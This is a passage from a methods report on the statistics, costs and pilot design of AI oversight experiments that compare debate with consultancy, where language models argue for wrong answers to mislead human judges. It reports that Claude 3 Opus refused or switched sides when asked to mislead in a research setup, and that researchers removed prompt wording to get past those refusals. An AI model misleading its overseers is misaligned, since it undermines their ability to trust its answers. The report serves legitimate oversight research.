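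The study had two other weaknesses that more judgments would not have removed. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team and knew what the study was testing, and the participants served as both debaters and judges. The researchers also introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates had begun. By then judges had more practice with debates, which may have improved their accuracy in consultancies, but they were still learning how to question a lone consultant, which may have lowered it. The group of participants also changed over those months. Adjusting for differences between judges doesn't correct for what each judge learned over time.

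The evidence that debates between people took fewer rounds than consultancies is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.0001. Debate would have had that advantage even if the two protocols had been equally accurate.

### A larger study with the same gap

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) soon ran a second test of debate against consultancy, with more judgments, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges again answered QuALITY questions without seeing the story, but all the debaters and consultants were language models. The team recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. It ignored their accuracy so that the answer key would not influence the selection.

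The main test had 47 questions, each about a different story, and 953 judgments. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment with 24 questions and 480 judgments, judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time.

The study compared the protocols in a static version, where judges read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, where they could ask questions. Debate's advantage had a p-value of 0.001 in the static version and 0.048 in the interactive version, so a small change in the data could have made the interactive result non-significant. Judges of debates were equally accurate in both versions, so the higher p-value is not evidence that asking questions weakens debate.

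With both versions combined, the standard error of the ten-point gap is about 2.4 points if the judgments are independent. If the benefit of debate instead varies with a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and 10 points across judges, the standard error rises to 4.4 points, but the gap is still significant (p of about 0.02). Khan and colleagues also ran seven smaller experiments beforehand, varying the models, prompts and argument lengths. Debate came out ahead in all six that included both protocols. The same group of judges worked on these experiments, so the six results aren't independent, but the advantage clearly didn't depend on one particular prompt.

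Achieving this precision took judges more than a thousand hours. They made 6,476 judgments, only 15% of which belonged to the main test. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time would have cost at least $20,000.

The intervals in the table are this report's own calculations. They treat judgments as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. For the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, the difference is the effect of adding arguments. For the study by Bowman and colleagues, it is the effect of adding the assistant. For the others, it is debate minus consultancy.

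| Study | Judges | Questions | Judgments | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | about 740 | about 2,200 per condition | −1.6 | −4 to 1 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | not stated | not stated | −2.6 | – |
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 4 | 100 per condition | 400 per condition | 18 | 12 to 25 |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | 4 | 100 per condition | 400 per condition | 28 | 22 to 35 |
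| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | about 106 and 61 | 154 and 96 | 10 | 0 to 20 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 19 | about 75 and 76 | 87 and 76 | −2 | −15 to 11 |
| Khan and colleagues, both versions | 21 | 47 | 953 in total | 10 | 5 to 15 |

### Which findings held up

A result is fragile if a few different verdicts or another reasonable analysis would have changed the conclusion. It can still be true, and only further data can show whether it was wrong. The New York result was fragile when it appeared. The larger study found the same ten-point gap with different judges and debaters, which makes the result much more credible, because a more precise study would probably have found a smaller gap if the first had been badly exaggerated. However, both studies used hard questions about science fiction stories hidden from the judges, so their agreement is only weak evidence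 about other tasks. Rahman and colleagues have since tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, where judges start with firm beliefs, and Liu and colleagues' detective study suggests that rhetoric can sway judges even when two sides argue.

The two studies by Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, and their judges could search the story, so their null results don't contradict this advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why debate worked better in their own study: debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, judges could question the debaters, and judges never saw the full story.

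Later work makes the first two explanations less likely. In the static debates of Khan and colleagues, judges couldn't ask questions, yet debate still beat consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a language model as the judge, found equal accuracy for debates of one and two turns. Access to the story and the choice of comparison are therefore more plausible explanations. Judges who can search the story and read excerpts are already right about three quarters of the time, so arguments have less room to improve their accuracy than when judges start at 60%. A single experiment that varied only the judge's access to the story would test this directly.

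Studies with different AI debaters also disagree on whether judges do better with debate than with consultancy. With GPT-4 in both roles, Michael and colleagues found no significant difference: judges in New York were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second step picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Better debaters may explain the change, which would fit both teams' accounts, but so could chance. The interval for the New York comparison runs from −15 to 11 points, so the data are compatible with the ten-point advantage that the later study measured.

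The study's contrast between human and AI debaters is similarly uncertain. Debate had a ten-point advantage with human debaters and a two-point disadvantage with GPT-4, and only the first result was significant. The 12-point difference between them was not significant (standard error about 8, p ≈ 0.15), so the results don't establish that debate works only with skilled debaters.

The study has stronger evidence that GPT-4 was worse than people at misleading judges. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4 and 60% if it was a person. The difference has a p-value of about 0.003, assuming that half of the consultancies in each group were dishonest. The difference supports the view that debaters' skill affects what an experiment measures, though the study was too small to show that skill changes the advantage of debate.

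"No significant difference" means only that a study couldn't rule out a difference of zero. To show that two protocols are practically equal, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If that limit is 5 points and the protocols really are equal, the researcher needs about 1,140 judgments per protocol for an 80% chance of success, at the accuracies seen with GPT-4. The New York study had 87 judgments for one protocol and 76 for the other. At the $9 per judgment estimated earlier for a live AI debate, a study that size would cost about $20,000, slightly more than a study designed to detect a 5-point difference.

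Findings about consultancy have also depended on the setup. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because persuasion helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges became more accurate as consultants improved if the consultant spoke only once, but not if it spoke twice. In both studies, stronger debaters led to better verdicts, and this held with one turn and with two.

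### What small studies can do well

Small studies also have advantages that don't show up in a count of judgments, such as being able to rely on people who are hard to find, like the skilled student debaters in New York. The same small group would have had to complete 514 sessions instead of 250 to reach 80% power to detect a ten-point gap.

A small group also allows researchers to train participants and find out how they work. Michael and colleagues used their regular feedback sessions for this. Bowman and colleagues' eight participants each sent several pages of comments. They described, for example, how they asked the assistant about every answer separately and restarted the conversation in between to notice inconsistencies. What researchers learn this way doesn't make the accuracy figures more precise, but it helps the next team decide which instructions to give.

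The transcripts may have been the most useful product of the New York study. There were only 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, so the researchers could read the transcript of every one to look for the cause. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. Percentages from so few cases are rough, and the researchers were interpreting sessions from their own experiment. But when Khan and colleagues read the 161 wrong verdicts in their study, they found the same two leading causes, at 67% and 74%. The explanation held up with different debaters, even though the original study's p-value had barely reached significance.

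Other researchers can also reuse the material. Parrish and colleagues released their 2,944 arguments despite the null result, and the two-turn study built on them, which saved the cost of new ones. Khan and colleagues used 569 samples from the New York debates to train a model judge. A study whose main comparison was inconclusive can still save later researchers money if its transcripts and individual verdicts are published along with the averages.

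Most of these papers also make careful claims. Parrish and colleagues write that their study "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. Michael and colleagues call their results encouraging but preliminary, and they list untested cases, including judges with strong prior views and gaps in reasoning skill. These caveats help careful readers avoid the wrong conclusion, but readers still couldn't know whether the true advantage in New York was 2 points or 18, and a later team had to collect another 953 judgments to find out.

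## Using the same judges and the same questions for every protocol

A comparison is **paired** when it uses the same judges or the same questions under both protocols. Pairing can make the comparison more precise without paying for more judgments. Using the same judges cancels out differences in general skill, as in the earlier calculation, and using the same questions cancels out differences in difficulty.

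### How much noise pairing removes

Some studies record a score on a scale, such as the probability a judge assigns to the correct answer. The variance of the difference d between two paired scores is:

Var(d) = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

Here σA and σB are the standard deviations of the scores under the two protocols, and ρ is the correlation between paired scores. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) uses this formula to compare AI models that answer the same requests, some of which are easy for both models. If both standard deviations are 30 points and ρ is 0.4, pairing reduces the variance from 1,800 to 1,080, so the researcher needs 40% fewer judgments.

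*Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls this reduction "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing for model comparisons in general. In oversight experiments, pairing only by question is also nearly free, because different judges can answer the same question under different protocols. Pairing by judge is harder because people remember what they have read.

Most oversight studies score verdicts as right or wrong. If both verdicts in a pair are right, or both are wrong, the pair doesn't favor either protocol. Only the **discordant** pairs, in which one verdict is right and the other wrong, decide the comparison. The number of pairs needed for 80% power is:

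pairs = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − D²)]² / D²

In this formula, p is the share of discordant pairs and D is the difference in accuracy. Medical researchers plan comparisons of two tests on the same patients this way, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

Suppose accuracy is 74% with consultancy and 84% with debate. Suppose also that 20% of pairs are discordant, with 15% in debate's favor and 5% in consultancy's. The formula gives 155 pairs, or 310 judgments, compared with 514 without pairing. At $5 per judgment, pairing saves $1,020.

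| Discordant pairs (own calculation) | Correlation between the two verdicts | Pairs | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the lowest possible | 0.74 | 77 | 154 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 155 | 310 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 233 | 466 |
| 34% | 0 | 262 | 524 |

A discordance of 20% is optimistic because it requires a correlation of 0.43, whereas the earlier calculations assumed 0.1 for two judgments by the same judge. With a correlation of about 0.1, pairing saves less than a tenth of the judgments. A researcher who paid for 155 pairs expecting 20% discordance and got 30% would have about 62% power instead of 80%.

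The result would also depend on few verdicts. With 155 pairs and 20% discordance, only about 31 pairs would affect it, perhaps 23 favoring debate and 8 favoring consultancy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping results for every item, partly so that readers can see when a conclusion depends on a few such cases.

The usual test for discordant pairs is McNemar's test, which has several versions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version and the version with a continuity correction need considerably more pairs than the ordinary large-sample test. The mid-p version needs at most three more pairs than the ordinary test. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to plan a sample for McNemar's test with the free program G*Power, which requires the expected share of discordant pairs as an input.

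### Larger savings from judges who stay longer

Pairing by judge saves much more when each judge gives many judgments. In the earlier example, each judge gave ten judgments, and half of the judges worked under each protocol. That design needed 98 judges and 980 judgments, at a cost of $10,780. If each judge instead gives five judgments under each protocol, and the benefit of debate varies between judges by 10 points, the experiment needs 54 judges and 540 judgments, at a cost of $5,940.

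Judges then have to learn two protocols instead of one. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can tell when a language model's answer is wrong. Their 192 online participants spent a median of 18 minutes on the tutorial and 29 minutes on the four questions that followed. At an assumed $20 an hour, a second tutorial of that length would add $6 per judge, or $324 for the 54 judges, which would still leave most of the saving.

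### What judges carry from one session to the next

Ideally, the same person would judge the same question under both protocols, but someone who has followed a debate about a question can't judge it again without being influenced by what they learned. Judging another question about the same story causes a similar problem, so the New York team let each person judge only one question per story.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* goes further and gives each participant a single debate. In one of its experiments, participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. For example, after a debate about US policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the 57.6% for participants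 who judged the claim they had just read about. This suggests that a debate may affect judgments of other questions on the same topic, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes guessing. If the effect is real, a judge in a crossover experiment should see each topic only once, not just each question.

Judges also get better with practice and worse as they tire. If every judge does consultancy first and debate second, the researcher can't separate either effect from the effect of debate.

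The hardest problem to correct is that judges can learn from one protocol how to use the other. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after each session and met with them to discuss strategy. One piece of advice for consultancy was to argue for the opposing answer and see whether the consultant could disprove it. A judge who did this was filling in for the missing debater, and would probably do it better after watching many debates. This **carry-over** would raise accuracy in consultancy and make debate's advantage look smaller.

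Recchia and colleagues gave each participant only one protocol. This avoided carry-over between protocols, but it meant they could not cancel out differences in skill between judges. All participants could chat with the model, but only half first read its arguments for both answers. Each person answered one question on each of four topics (contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language), which kept related questions apart.

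### A rotation for two protocols

A researcher can get most of the benefit of pairing without asking any judge the same question twice. The researcher splits the questions into two sets, A and B, keeping questions on the same story or topic together, and then randomly assigns judges to four groups.

| Group | First half | Second half | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate on set A: 84% | Consultancy on set B: 72% | 12 points |
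| 2 | Debate on set B: 78% | Consultancy on set A: 78% | 0 points |
| 3 | Consultancy on set A: 74% | Debate on set B: 82% | 8 points |
| 4 | Consultancy on set B: 68% | Debate on set A: 88% | 20 points |

Every judge works under both protocols on different questions, and every question appears under both protocols with different judges. The accuracies are invented, on the assumption that debate adds 10 points, set B is 6 points harder and practice adds 4 points in the second half. No single group's difference equals debate's 10-point advantage, but the four differences average exactly 10 points.

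The rotation doesn't remove carry-over that works in only one direction. Suppose experience with debate adds another 6 points to later consultancies, while experience with consultancy adds nothing to later debates. Debate's measured advantage would then shrink by 6 points in the group that starts with debate and stay the same in the other group, so the average would fall from 10 to 7. The first half alone would still give the correct 10 points, because no judge has used the other protocol yet. But that comparison uses half of the judgments and compares different judges, so it loses the gain from pairing. A researcher who expects strong carry-over should therefore give each judge one protocol from the start.

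Dropouts can also upset the balance. If tired judges leave after the first half, the researcher has paid for their training but can't calculate a difference between protocols for them. Shorter sessions on separate days would reduce fatigue but give judges more opportunities to quit.

The researcher has to account for judges and questions together in the analysis. Recchia and colleagues planned regressions with terms for both, but some failed to produce usable estimates. One likely reason is that four answers per person were too few. In a rotation, a simpler first step is to calculate one difference per judge, as in the last column of the table, then average those differences within each group before averaging across the groups.

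The analysis also needs to account for several questions drawn from the same story. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for questions that share a passage, because their scores tend to be correlated even after pairing.

### Consultancy first, debate second

The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues used many of the same judges for both protocols but did not rotate the order. Judges decided whether claims such as "COVID-19 does not have a humidity or temperature dependent niche" were true. Half of the judges held mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

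Each judge began the session by giving a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which acted either as a single consultant or as two debaters. The researchers gave the model web sources for both sides, including unreliable ones that supported the false version. After every round, the judge wrote a comment or question of at least 50 characters. At the end of the session, the judge gave a second verdict and confidence rating, along with a written explanation.

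All 68 judges started with consultancy and completed 448 usable sessions. The researchers then chose 51 of them for debate, favoring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and collected another 448 sessions. The final verdicts were right 70.1% of the time with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

| Judges | Consultancy, first to final verdict | Debate, first to final verdict | Gap in final accuracy |
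|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% to 55.9% | 64.2% to 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 59.3% to 64.3% | 62.0% to 69.0% | 4.7 points |
| All | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% | 10.1 points |

The gap was significant for mainstream judges but not for skeptical ones (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups was not itself significant (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more.

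Reusing judges saved about $1,480, the cost of screening for 51 new judges for the debate phase at $29 per qualified judge. The returning judges also already knew the website and the task, and had shown that they would write useful comments.

The savings came with two weaknesses in the comparison. Judges had each done an average of 6.6 consultancies before the debate phase began, so they may have become better at questioning an AI system. The debates also had a better group of judges, because the researchers had dropped those whose work seemed less careful.

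Selection alone is unlikely to explain debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy, but selection and practice together could account for a good part of it. As a rough calculation, suppose the 17 judges who left after consultancy had done an average number of sessions and been right only half of the time. The remaining 51 would then have been right in about 63% of their consultancies, and debate's advantage would shrink to about 7 points. To explain the whole gap, the 17 would have to have been right only about 30% of the time, far worse than guessing.

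The first verdicts partly address this worry. Judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 61.4% before the consultancies, a difference of 1.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 3. The judges in the debate phase therefore did not know much more about the claims, and the claims were not much easier. But a first verdict measures only what a judge knows without help. The researchers selected judges for how well they engaged and reasoned, and the effects of that selection and of practice at questioning an AI system would show up only once the arguments began.

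The changes in judges' verdicts are better evidence. Judges who started with the wrong verdict corrected it in 45% of debates and 46% of consultancies, while those who started with the right verdict abandoned it in 15% of debates and 31% of consultancies (own calculation, using session counts derived from the published percentages). Nearly all of debate's advantage therefore came from judges keeping verdicts that were already right. If practice had just made judges harder to persuade, they would also have kept more of their wrong verdicts. Practice may still have made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

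Two reanalyses would help without requiring new judgments. The first would compare debate with consultancy for only the 51 judges who did both, which removes the effect of selection. Rahman and colleagues' regression partly does this by including a term for each judge. The second would check whether each judge was more accurate in later consultancies than in early ones, which would suggest that judges improved with practice. A future study could avoid both problems at almost no extra cost by selecting judges after a trial session and then having a random half start with debate.

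### First verdicts as a way to reduce noise

Asking for a first verdict takes a few seconds and can make the final comparison more precise. Judges who are right at the start are more likely to be right at the end, so part of the variation in final verdicts is predictable. Using the first verdict as a **covariate** means adjusting for that part:

adjusted difference = difference in final accuracy − β × difference in first accuracy

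β is how much more often judges are right at the end if they were right at the start. In Rahman and colleagues' data, it was 0.40 for debate (85% against 45%) and 0.23 for consultancy (69% against 46%), or about 0.32 for both together.

An alternative is to compare how much accuracy changed under each protocol, which amounts to setting β to 1. The table shows the results of applying each method to the 896 sessions, treated as independent.

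| Method (own calculation) | Debate's advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdicts only | 10.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Change from first to final verdict | 8.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Final verdicts with the first as a covariate | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |

Comparing changes in score is less precise here than ignoring the first verdicts. When scores vary equally before and after the session, subtracting the first score helps only if its correlation with the final score is above 0.5. Using the first score as a covariate reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation, so it helps a little even when the correlation is low. In this case, 896 sessions with the covariate are about as informative as 1,000 without it.

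The choice of method matters more when the groups start far apart. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate's advantage is 9 points in final accuracy, 19 points in the change, and 12 points after adjusting for starting accuracy with an assumed β of 0.3. If the debate group started lower only by chance, part of its rise was also due to chance, and 19 points is an overestimate. The percentages imply 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the standard error of the 9-point gap is between 7 and 8 points. The rise within the debate group was significant (p = 0.028), but that test doesn't compare debate with consultancy.

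First verdicts can't reduce noise if judges have no idea of the answer. In New York, where judges almost always began near 50%, their initial probabilities predicted almost nothing. First verdicts are most useful when judges already have knowledge or firm beliefs about the question.

### When the first verdict changes the second

Asking for a verdict may also affect the judge. A judge who has just called a claim false may look for reasons to keep that answer, or may think about the claim more carefully. This would matter most if it affected the protocols differently. For example, a committed judge may resist a lone consultant but find support for their answer in a debate. Rahman et al. and Recchia et al. asked for a first answer in every session, so we can't tell from their data whether asking made a difference.

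The debaters in New York could see the judge's current probabilities and adapt their arguments to them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded the first verdicts without showing them to the debaters, so the measurement did not change the arguments.

To test whether asking for a first verdict changes debate's advantage, a researcher could ask a random half of the judges for one and compare them with the rest. But with 896 sessions, this would reliably detect only a change of about 18 points or more (own calculation, at an accuracy of 65%). The researcher therefore has to decide whether the gain in precision justifies the risk of a smaller, undetected change.

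Measuring judges' general ability instead avoids committing them to an answer, but it takes longer and predicts accuracy less well. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants tests of numeracy and reasoning, which took a median of 18 minutes, more than a quarter of the paid time. Numeracy predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.25, so adjusting for it would remove only about 6% of the variance between participants. Spending the testing time on more questions would probably have improved precision more.

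## What a pilot can and cannot tell

Most of the calculations so far use numbers that a researcher has to guess before starting, such as the minutes per judgment or the share of judgments lost to exclusions. A pilot, a small first study that tests the setup, can replace some of these guesses with measurements. It can also show that the experiment won't work, which is often the most valuable thing to learn early, but it gives a poor estimate of how large the effect is.

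### What a pilot measures well

Pilots are good at catching problems that affect many participants. If one judge in five misreads the instructions, a pilot with ten judges has an 89% chance of including at least one who does (own calculation). The researcher can ask judges to think aloud to find the misleading wording. *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research* (Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues, 2026) also recommends pilots for learning how many people drop out, how many responses are usable and whether scores bunch at the floor or ceiling.

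In an oversight experiment, the gap between judge and adviser must also be wide enough that a dishonest adviser has a real chance of misleading the judge. Otherwise, the main study can't show whether a protocol protects judges from being misled.

The table shows how precisely a pilot with 30 judges would measure four quantities. Each judge gives one judgment, 15 judges work under each protocol, and eight of the consultancies are dishonest. The results are invented, and the first row assumes that completion times vary by about 40%.

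| Quantity | Pilot result | 95% interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment | 20 minutes | 17 to 24 minutes |
| Judgments to exclude | 3 of 30 | 2% to 27% |
| Dishonest advisers who mislead the judge | 0 of 8 | 0% to 37% |
| Debate's advantage over consultancy | 10 points | −19 to 39 points |

The first three results are rough but usable. Even if the exclusion rate were at the top of its interval, a usable judgment would cost only 36% more than a paid one. The last result is consistent with debate either helping a lot or doing serious harm.

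### Two pilots with coding questions

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how a New York University team, including some of the researchers from the earlier debate study, tried to replace hidden text with a real difference in skill. Judges with no programming experience saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. One function built a sequence by adding the previous three numbers, and the judge had to choose between 21 and 24 (the correct answer). Language models argued for the answers in debates or consultancies, and judges could also search the web.

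Each pilot had five judges, who had all worked on the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues and needed little training. Each judge did two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions, so each pilot produced ten debates and ten consultancies.

| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | HumanEval, easier programming exercises | APPS, harder ones |
| Debaters and consultants | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
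| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Same, honest consultant | 84% | 65.6% |
| Same, dishonest consultant | 80% | 87.5% |
| Average turns, debate and consultancy | 5.5 and 7.4 | 7.6 and 8.1 |
| Average searches, debate and consultancy | 1.6 and 2.3 | 1.9 and 0.8 |

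In the first pilot, the dishonest models were bad at lying. One function counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", and a consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contained one. When the judge pressed for evidence, the consultant resorted to a metaphorical reading of the code. One debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Another judge followed the computation step by step and solved the question without relying on either side.

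The team responded by using harder questions and switching to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. The team had to remove those instructions, and even then the model often refused on easy questions or switched to the correct side. On harder questions it refused less, but the honest side also made more mistakes. On one harder question, a consultant kept repeating a list of intermediate values to show that the answer was 2. The answer is 2, but one of the listed values was wrong (own calculation). The judge noticed only that the consultant never changed its evidence, and took this as a sign of honesty.

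The pilots also showed that judges barely used the search tool. Some searched only for a variable name, which has no meaning outside the function. This mattered because a dishonest model could in principle invent its own consistent rules for the programming language, and a judge who never looked anything up couldn't catch it.

### Why the team was right to stop

The team dropped this version of the project because dishonest advisers failed to mislead the judges. The published averages imply that five consultancies in the first pilot and two in the second were dishonest, and that the judge reached the right verdict in all seven (own calculation). The only wrong verdict in a consultancy came after the judge heard an honest adviser.

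Seven is a small number, but the team didn't need a precise estimate. In the earlier New York study, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. Advisers who misled judges that often would have only about a 3% chance of failing seven times in a row. Seetahul and colleagues likewise say that a small pilot can be enough when a manipulation is worth using only if it produces a clearly noticeable change.

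The count is much weaker evidence for the second pilot alone, where two failures out of two would be unsurprising even with skilled liars. For that pilot, the case for stopping rests on the transcripts, the refusals and the honest side's mistakes, and it applies only to those two models and prompts. The team had not tried fine-tuning a model to argue for wrong answers or using a model that had not been trained against deception.

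Ranking the protocols on the same data would have been a mistake. Consultancy came out ahead in both pilots, but the 95% interval for 8 correct verdicts out of 10 runs from about 44% to 97%, and for 10 out of 10 from about 69% to 100%. Even if debate's true accuracy were 84% and consultancy's 74%, consultancy would still come out ahead in one in five pilots of this size. Pooling the two pilots gives 16 of 20 for debate and 19 of 20 for consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.34), even without allowing for the repeated judges and questions. Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same question, about a function that looks like a routine base conversion but, as printed, subtracts where a conversion would divide.

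More judgments wouldn't have made the comparison informative either, because these advisers posed no danger to judges and so debate had nothing to protect them from. The team therefore didn't count the pilots as a negative result for debate.

Stopping probably saved several thousand dollars. At the working speeds and the $20 an hour assumed earlier for New York, the 40 sessions would have cost about $540 in judges' pay. A main study with the 514 judgments needed to detect a ten-point gap would have cost about $7,000.

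A similar pilot could test the gap better for the same money by leaving out debate and running 20 consultancies, ten of them dishonest. The researcher should also decide beforehand which result would justify going ahead. According to *A tutorial on pilot studies*, most pilot projects submitted to one ethics board had no clear criteria for success. The researcher could, for example, proceed only if at least three of the ten dishonest advisers mislead the judge. With advisers as persuasive as the human consultants in New York, the pilot would meet this criterion 83% of the time. With advisers like GPT-4 in the same study, which misled judges 13% of the time, it would meet the criterion 13% of the time.

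If a team keeps changing the questions until consultancy fails, it limits what the main study can claim. Debate has more room to do better, and the result applies only where a lone adviser can mislead people. This is a reasonable case to study, but readers need to know that the researchers selected it.

### Why a pilot shouldn't set the sample size

The gap measured in a small pilot is too imprecise to put into the sample-size formula. Suppose the true accuracies are again 74% and 84%, and the pilot has 20 judgments per protocol. Its estimate of the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points, so any of the results in the table could easily occur.

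| Gap in the pilot | Judgments planned per protocol | Cost at $5 each | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,025 | $10,250 | over 99% |
| 10 points | 257 | $2,570 | 80% |
| 20 points | 65 | $650 | 29% |
| 30 points | 29 | $290 | 15% |

Suppose the team has $3,000 for the main study, enough for 300 judgments per protocol, and goes ahead only if the pilot result suggests that 300 will be enough. This requires a gap of at least 9.2 points in the pilot, which happens about half the time. In those pilots the gap averages about 20 points, twice the true gap, and the main studies planned from them have an average power of about 39% (own calculation). In the other half, the team gives up on an effect it could have found. Spending the full $3,000 regardless of the pilot result would have given 86% power.

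Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this **follow-up bias**. Their simulations show that it leaves main studies underpowered even without publication bias. They also found a separate problem with η², a measure of how much of the variation an experimental condition explains, and advise against using it to plan a sample. A plain difference in accuracy avoids the problem with η² but is still subject to follow-up bias.

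A researcher can instead plan for the smallest difference that would matter. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* (Sim, 2019) argues that choosing this difference is a matter of judgment and that pilot data can't supply it. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes this difference as the strongest basis for a sample size, because the researcher then knows the study's power to detect the difference they care about, whatever the true effect turns out to be. A team might decide, for example, that debate isn't worth its extra cost unless it raises accuracy by at least five points. As calculated earlier, detecting a five-point difference takes 1,124 judgments per protocol, or $11,240 for both protocols at $5 per judgment. A team with $3,000 would know before starting that it can't afford this, and could decide whether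 a study that can detect a nine-point difference is still worthwhile.

Sim accepts using a pilot to estimate a standard deviation or the comparison group's success rate. For verdicts scored as right or wrong, an approximate consultancy accuracy is enough. For confidence ratings, the pilot has to measure the variance. A common rule of thumb is 12 participants per group, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* attributes to the precision of the variance estimate. Even with 12 people in each of two groups, the main study could need anywhere from 0.6 to 2 times the sample size calculated from the pilot (own calculation).

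Pilots are worse at measuring how similar a judge's judgments are to each other. A pilot with ten judges making four judgments each can't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of 0.3, yet in a study with ten judgments per judge, a correlation of 0.3 would nearly quadruple the number of judgments needed. It's safer to use a cautious estimate from a larger study.

### When twelve people set the price

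Even a pilot's completion times can mislead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people acting as jurors divide the blame for harm involving an AI system. They had $3,000 for participants and Prolific's fee, and wanted to pay $15 an hour. The first 12 people took a median of 35 minutes and 37 seconds, so the researchers planned for 40 minutes, set the base pay at $10 and aimed for 200 participants. The median for the full sample was 48 minutes and 18 seconds, which cut the base rate to $12.42 an hour. Prolific did not let them raise the base pay afterwards, because the rate was still above the $12 an hour it recommends.

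In this case, the participants bore the cost of the error. Paying them $15 an hour for the actual median time would have required $12.08 each, and with the same bonuses and fee, the budget would have covered about 170 people instead of 203 (own calculation). In a study that pays judges by the hour, a similar increase in average time would raise the wage bill by 36%.

Chance alone could explain much of the difference. If completion times vary by about 40%, the 95% interval around the median of those 12 people runs from about 27 to 47 minutes. A researcher can guard against this by budgeting for the upper end of the interval, about a third above the median from 12 people or a fifth above the median from 30.

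A pilot of 12 people also reveals little about rare exclusions. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 13 of the 212 people who finished, nine for apparent AI use and four for failing both attention checks. At that rate, there is a 47% chance that nobody in a group of 12 would need to be excluded. Dropout was more common and would have shown up quickly. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, after the researchers had encouraged anyone who struggled with the training questions to leave.

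### How much of the budget to risk

For clinical trials, *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* looks for the pilot size that minimises the total number of participants in the pilot and main trial. This makes sense when the pilot is meant to estimate a variance. In oversight research, a pilot is more useful for avoiding a main study that could not have worked.

A pilot that costs 10% of the budget is therefore worth running if it has more than a one in ten chance of exposing a flaw that would make the main data worthless. A pilot of that size reduces precision only slightly. Spending a share x of the budget on a pilot multiplies the minimum detectable difference by 1/√(1 − x), so a 10% pilot raises it from 9 points to about 9.5, and a 30% pilot raises it to about 10.8.

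A reasonable rule is to set aside up to 10% of the budget for piloting a new setup and to spend it in two rounds, because a team that changes the task after the first round has to test the new version too. For a setup that other researchers have already used successfully, 2% or 3% should be enough to check the timing and the software. With a $10,000 budget, each round for a new setup would get $500, or about 36 sessions at the estimated price of the coding pilots. With $2,000, the whole 10% would buy only about 14 sessions, and the team should use most of them to test whether dishonest advisers can mislead anyone.

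### Whether to pool the pilot with the main data

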